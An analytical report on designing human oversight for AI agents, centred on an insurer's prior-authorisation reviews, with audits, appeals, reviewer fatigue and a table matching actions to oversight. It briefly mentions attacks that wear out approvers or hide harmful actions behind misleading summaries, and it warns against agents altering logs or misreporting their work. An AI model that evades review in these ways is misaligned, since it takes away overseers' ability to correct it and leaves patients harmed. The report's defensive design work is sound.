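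For the insurer, a human check would be useful just after the agent has gathered the records. Whenever the agent is heading for a refusal or partial approval, the software could show a records clerk which documents it found and which pages it could not read. The clerk needs no medical training to see that a scanned letter is missing from the count. At two minutes each, the 200 checks take less than seven hours, so one clerk could do them all. The agent could then redo any incomplete case before a clinician spent time on it.

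Mitchell and colleagues recommend a related measure, batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This works well for a programmer, who can understand 12 related edits better as a group than one by one. At the insurer, a batch should contain everything the agent did for one patient. A batch of 50 patients would encourage reviewers to sign off on cases without reading them, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did.

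The reviewer also needs more options than accept and reject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Amazon product that can hand control back to a person, who changes the details of an action before the agent continues. A clinician could change six physiotherapy sessions to twelve without restarting the case.

### Reviewing only unfavourable outcomes

Most of the reduction from 24 reviewers to five comes from letting full approvals through without human review. Anthropic's usage policy and the Medicare Advantage rules already treat full approvals differently from other decisions. The argument for doing so depends more on who bears the loss from a mistake than on any experiment.

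Not everyone agrees on which decisions a person should approve. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft gives health insurance claims as its example of decisions where a person might approve every one, because accuracy matters more than speed. That makes sense for claims after treatment, some of which are fraudulent, but less for prior authorisation, where a doctor has already asked for the care. The insurer could still review approvals of especially risky treatments, which would take one more reviewer if there were 40 a day.

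The insurer can't rely on the agent to identify which outcomes are unfavourable. A letter that "approves" a scan after two more weeks of physiotherapy is a refusal for now. Conventional software can compare what the doctor requested with what the letter grants and send any difference to a clinician. Requests that the agent has put on hold should also go to a clinician after a few days.

The design doesn't suit hiring, where an offer to one applicant means a rejection for others. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's framework, keeps a human checkpoint at both shortlisting and final selection. It trains recruiters to expect particular errors, such as the agent misreading an unconventional career. The training helps only if recruiters also look at some of the applicants the agent ranked low.

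### Automated checks that pass hard cases to people

A second model can review every case and refer the doubtful ones to a person. The cybersecurity agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions, and adding human approval for high-stakes ones. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model blocked only about six percentage points less unrequested activity than people who approved every action, a gap probably too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's classifier did far better than its testers at stopping dangerous commands.

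Those results concern actions that a user hadn't asked for or that could damage a system. Coverage decisions are harder to check, particularly if the software uses the agent's confidence to decide which cases to send to a human reviewer. The knee case would have looked easy because the record showed four weeks and six were required. Checks for missing evidence would be more useful. Software could flag unreadable pages, a referral to a clinic whose records the insurer doesn't have, or a doctor's note that says the patient "completed physiotherapy" when the agent counted only four weeks.

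Since the law often requires a clinician to review refusals anyway, the insurer could use these flags to divide the clinicians' time. If 40 flagged cases got 20 minutes each and the other 160 got seven and a half, the total would still be 33 hours. But an error in an unflagged case would get less attention than before.

Someone also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is available. IMDA recommends denying the action by default if the agent can't reach a supervisor. At the insurer, this default must stop the agent from sending the letter, but never stop the care itself. The patient is still waiting while the letter is held, so the hold needs a deadline.

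Automated referral can also fail under attack. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work at Google DeepMind on attacks that wear approvers out or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. A reviewer who can open the original documents has some defence against misleading summaries.

### Delays that allow cancellation

An agent's actions could wait for an hour or a day and then take effect unless someone cancels them, just as some email programs wait a few seconds before sending a message so the writer can cancel it. No published trial appears to have measured how often people use such a delay to stop an agent's mistake. The closest official advice is about undoing actions afterwards. The cybersecurity agencies, for example, recommend ways to roll a system back to a known good state.

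A delay takes staff time only if somebody uses it to review the decision. If nobody does, the patient waits an extra day for an unreviewed refusal.

Delays should work better when the notice goes to the person most likely to spot the mistake. The insurer could tell the patient and her doctor that it has found only four weeks of physiotherapy and will refuse the scan unless it hears of more within two days. She could then send the missing letter before the insurer refused the scan. Two days would fit within the week that Medicare Advantage plans have to decide standard requests, but would be too long for urgent ones. Very ill patients are also less likely to reply, so silence shouldn't count as agreement or replace the clinician's review.

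For a shopping agent, a short delay may be enough by itself, because the buyer knows what she wanted.

### Random audits

In an audit, a second doctor makes a new decision on each case in a random sample, preferably without seeing the first conclusion. If the insurer audits 20 of its 200 reviewed cases each day, this takes another three hours and twenty minutes a day. Over a month of 20 working days, the audits cover 400 of 4,000 cases.

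If 1% of the decisions were still wrong after review, the auditor would find about four errors. The insurer could then estimate its true error rate at between 0.4% and 2.5%. But about 36 other patients would have received wrong decisions that month, and the audit would not directly help them.

Audits are better at detecting when a system has suddenly got worse. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 10%, a day's sample would have an 88% chance of containing at least one error. A single error would prove little, since even at the normal rate about 18% of daily samples would contain at least one. If the audits found about two errors a day for several days, the insurer would have good reason to suspend the agent.

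Random audits are therefore a sensible main control for the 800 full approvals, where a mistake seldom hurts the patient. For refusals, audits should supplement individual review.

### Appeals to a person who can reverse the decision

Appeals bring in what the patient knows, and they take little staff time. If 5% of the 200 patients appealed, the share Cigna expected for its own denials, the insurer would have ten appeals a day. At half an hour each, including a phone call, they would take five hours.

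The low number is also the main weakness. The insurer can make appeals easier if its letter lists the documents it relied on and gives a phone number for someone with authority to reverse the decision. That person should have had no part in the refusal.

One patient's appeal can also help patients who don't appeal. Once the knee patient's appeal reveals the unread scan, the insurer can find the month's other refusals whose records had unreadable pages and reopen them.

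The insurer needs about 42 hours of clinicians' time to review all 200 cases for ten minutes each, carry out the daily audit and handle the appeals. The work takes six clinicians and the records clerk, whereas reviewing everything once would take 24 clinicians.

### Keeping reviewers fit for the work

Mitchell and colleagues focus more on the condition of the person reviewing cases than on how many cases that person sees. Their proposals include enforced breaks, shifts that split long tasks among several people, and rotation between work with and without AI. They would also remove output targets that discourage scrutiny. The insurer, then, should not pay or promote clinicians for the number of files they close.

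Other measures would change how clinicians review cases. The software could let a clinician choose when, or whether, to see the agent's draft. It could also ask her what evidence would change her mind before she approves a refusal. IMDA similarly suggests a written justification for high-risk approvals. At 30 seconds each, 200 written answers a day would add an hour and forty minutes of work. Tired clinicians might start pasting the same sentence into every file, though an auditor could easily notice that.

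Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the whole set of measures on agents. They accept that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Breaks and rotation work even after a reviewer's judgment has started to slip, because they don't depend on her noticing the decline.

### How an outsider could check that review is real

A regulator can start by using payroll records to estimate how long reviewers can spend on each case, which requires no access to the software. If the insurer makes 200 unfavourable decisions a day and employs two reviewers for seven hours each, the average review can't exceed 4.2 minutes, regardless of the review policy in its manual.

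Records of the time spent on each case can help show whether people are really reviewing them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the case is more complicated. A clinician who spends two minutes on both a six-page file and a 600-page one is probably not reading either. Very short times are good evidence that no real review took place, but long times prove little, because the clinician may have opened the file and then done something else.

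Logs of what the reviewer saw are more informative. The software should record the draft she received, which documents she opened and what she changed. An investigator can then find out in a minute if she never opened the second clinic's letter. The agent must not be able to alter these records. The cybersecurity agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. An auditor should also compare the agent's account of its work with the raw record of its tool calls.

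IMDA recommends tracking override rates and warns that a low rate may mean rubber-stamping. A regulator can interpret the override rate only by comparing the agent's error rate before review with the error rate after it, and measuring both takes a lot of work. Distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 1% error rate with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 cases before review and another 2,300 after it. At ten minutes a case, that is more than 750 hours of doctors' time.

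Planting errors in the clinicians' queue is a faster way to measure how many they catch. An outside tester who added two each working day would have planted 40 after a month. If the clinicians caught 30, their true catch rate for such errors would probably be between 60% and 86%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test error could trigger a break or retraining. The planted errors should include missing evidence as well as obvious contradictions.

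Mitchell and colleagues warn that all of this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge staff. People also adapt to whatever their employer measures, for instance by leaving files open for exactly ten minutes. IMDA's suggestion to look for reviewers whose decisions differ from the norm could backfire. If four of the five clinicians approve everything, this check will flag the one who reads the files. An outsider should therefore use several of these measures together and report results for the insurer as a whole, since the insurer decides how much time its reviewers get.

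### Matching the oversight to the action

An agent may need a person's approval for some steps but not others. The FSB's June draft suggests having one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that UK companies whose agents move money or arrange borrowing must also work out which of those activities require the financial regulator's authorisation.

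The table covers agents that run on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so that company's usage policies apply along with the law. It lists the least oversight that seems defensible for each kind of action. The evidence is stronger for the technical actions near the top than for decisions about people.

| What the agent does | Lightest defensible oversight | Legal or contractual limits |
|---|---|---|
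| Reads records it has permission to use | Access limits and logs | If it is gathering evidence for a refusal, the reviewer needs the full record |
| Edits files that the user can restore | A sandbox or an action classifier | Usually none |
| Deletes important data or changes a live system | An action classifier, plus a person's approval of the specific action | Depends on the system |
| Buys something within the user's preset limit | An enforced spending cap, a prompt notice and a chance to cancel or return it | Relief for an agent's own mistakes is uncertain |
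| Spends above the limit or borrows money | The user's approval of the exact transaction | The agent's provider may need financial authorisation |
| Files a claim or visa application for its user | The user reads the final version before the agent files it | Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer for some documents, such as tax returns |
| Approves care in full | Random audits | OpenAI's policy appears to require human review; EU law may require consent or a specific national rule |
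| Refuses or reduces care | A clinician reviews the full record beforehand, and the patient can appeal | Medicare Advantage plans need a licensed professional with relevant expertise |
| Puts care on hold to ask for information | A deadline, after which a clinician takes over | In California, a clinician must decide any delay based on medical necessity |
| Shortlists job applicants | A recruiter checks the method and a sample of low-ranked applicants before rejecting anyone | Anthropic requires meaningful review of the ranking; Article 22 may require more |
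| Refuses a loan | A loan officer reviews the file beforehand, and the applicant gets specific reasons and an appeal | Both vendors require review, though US law alone would allow automation with accurate reasons |
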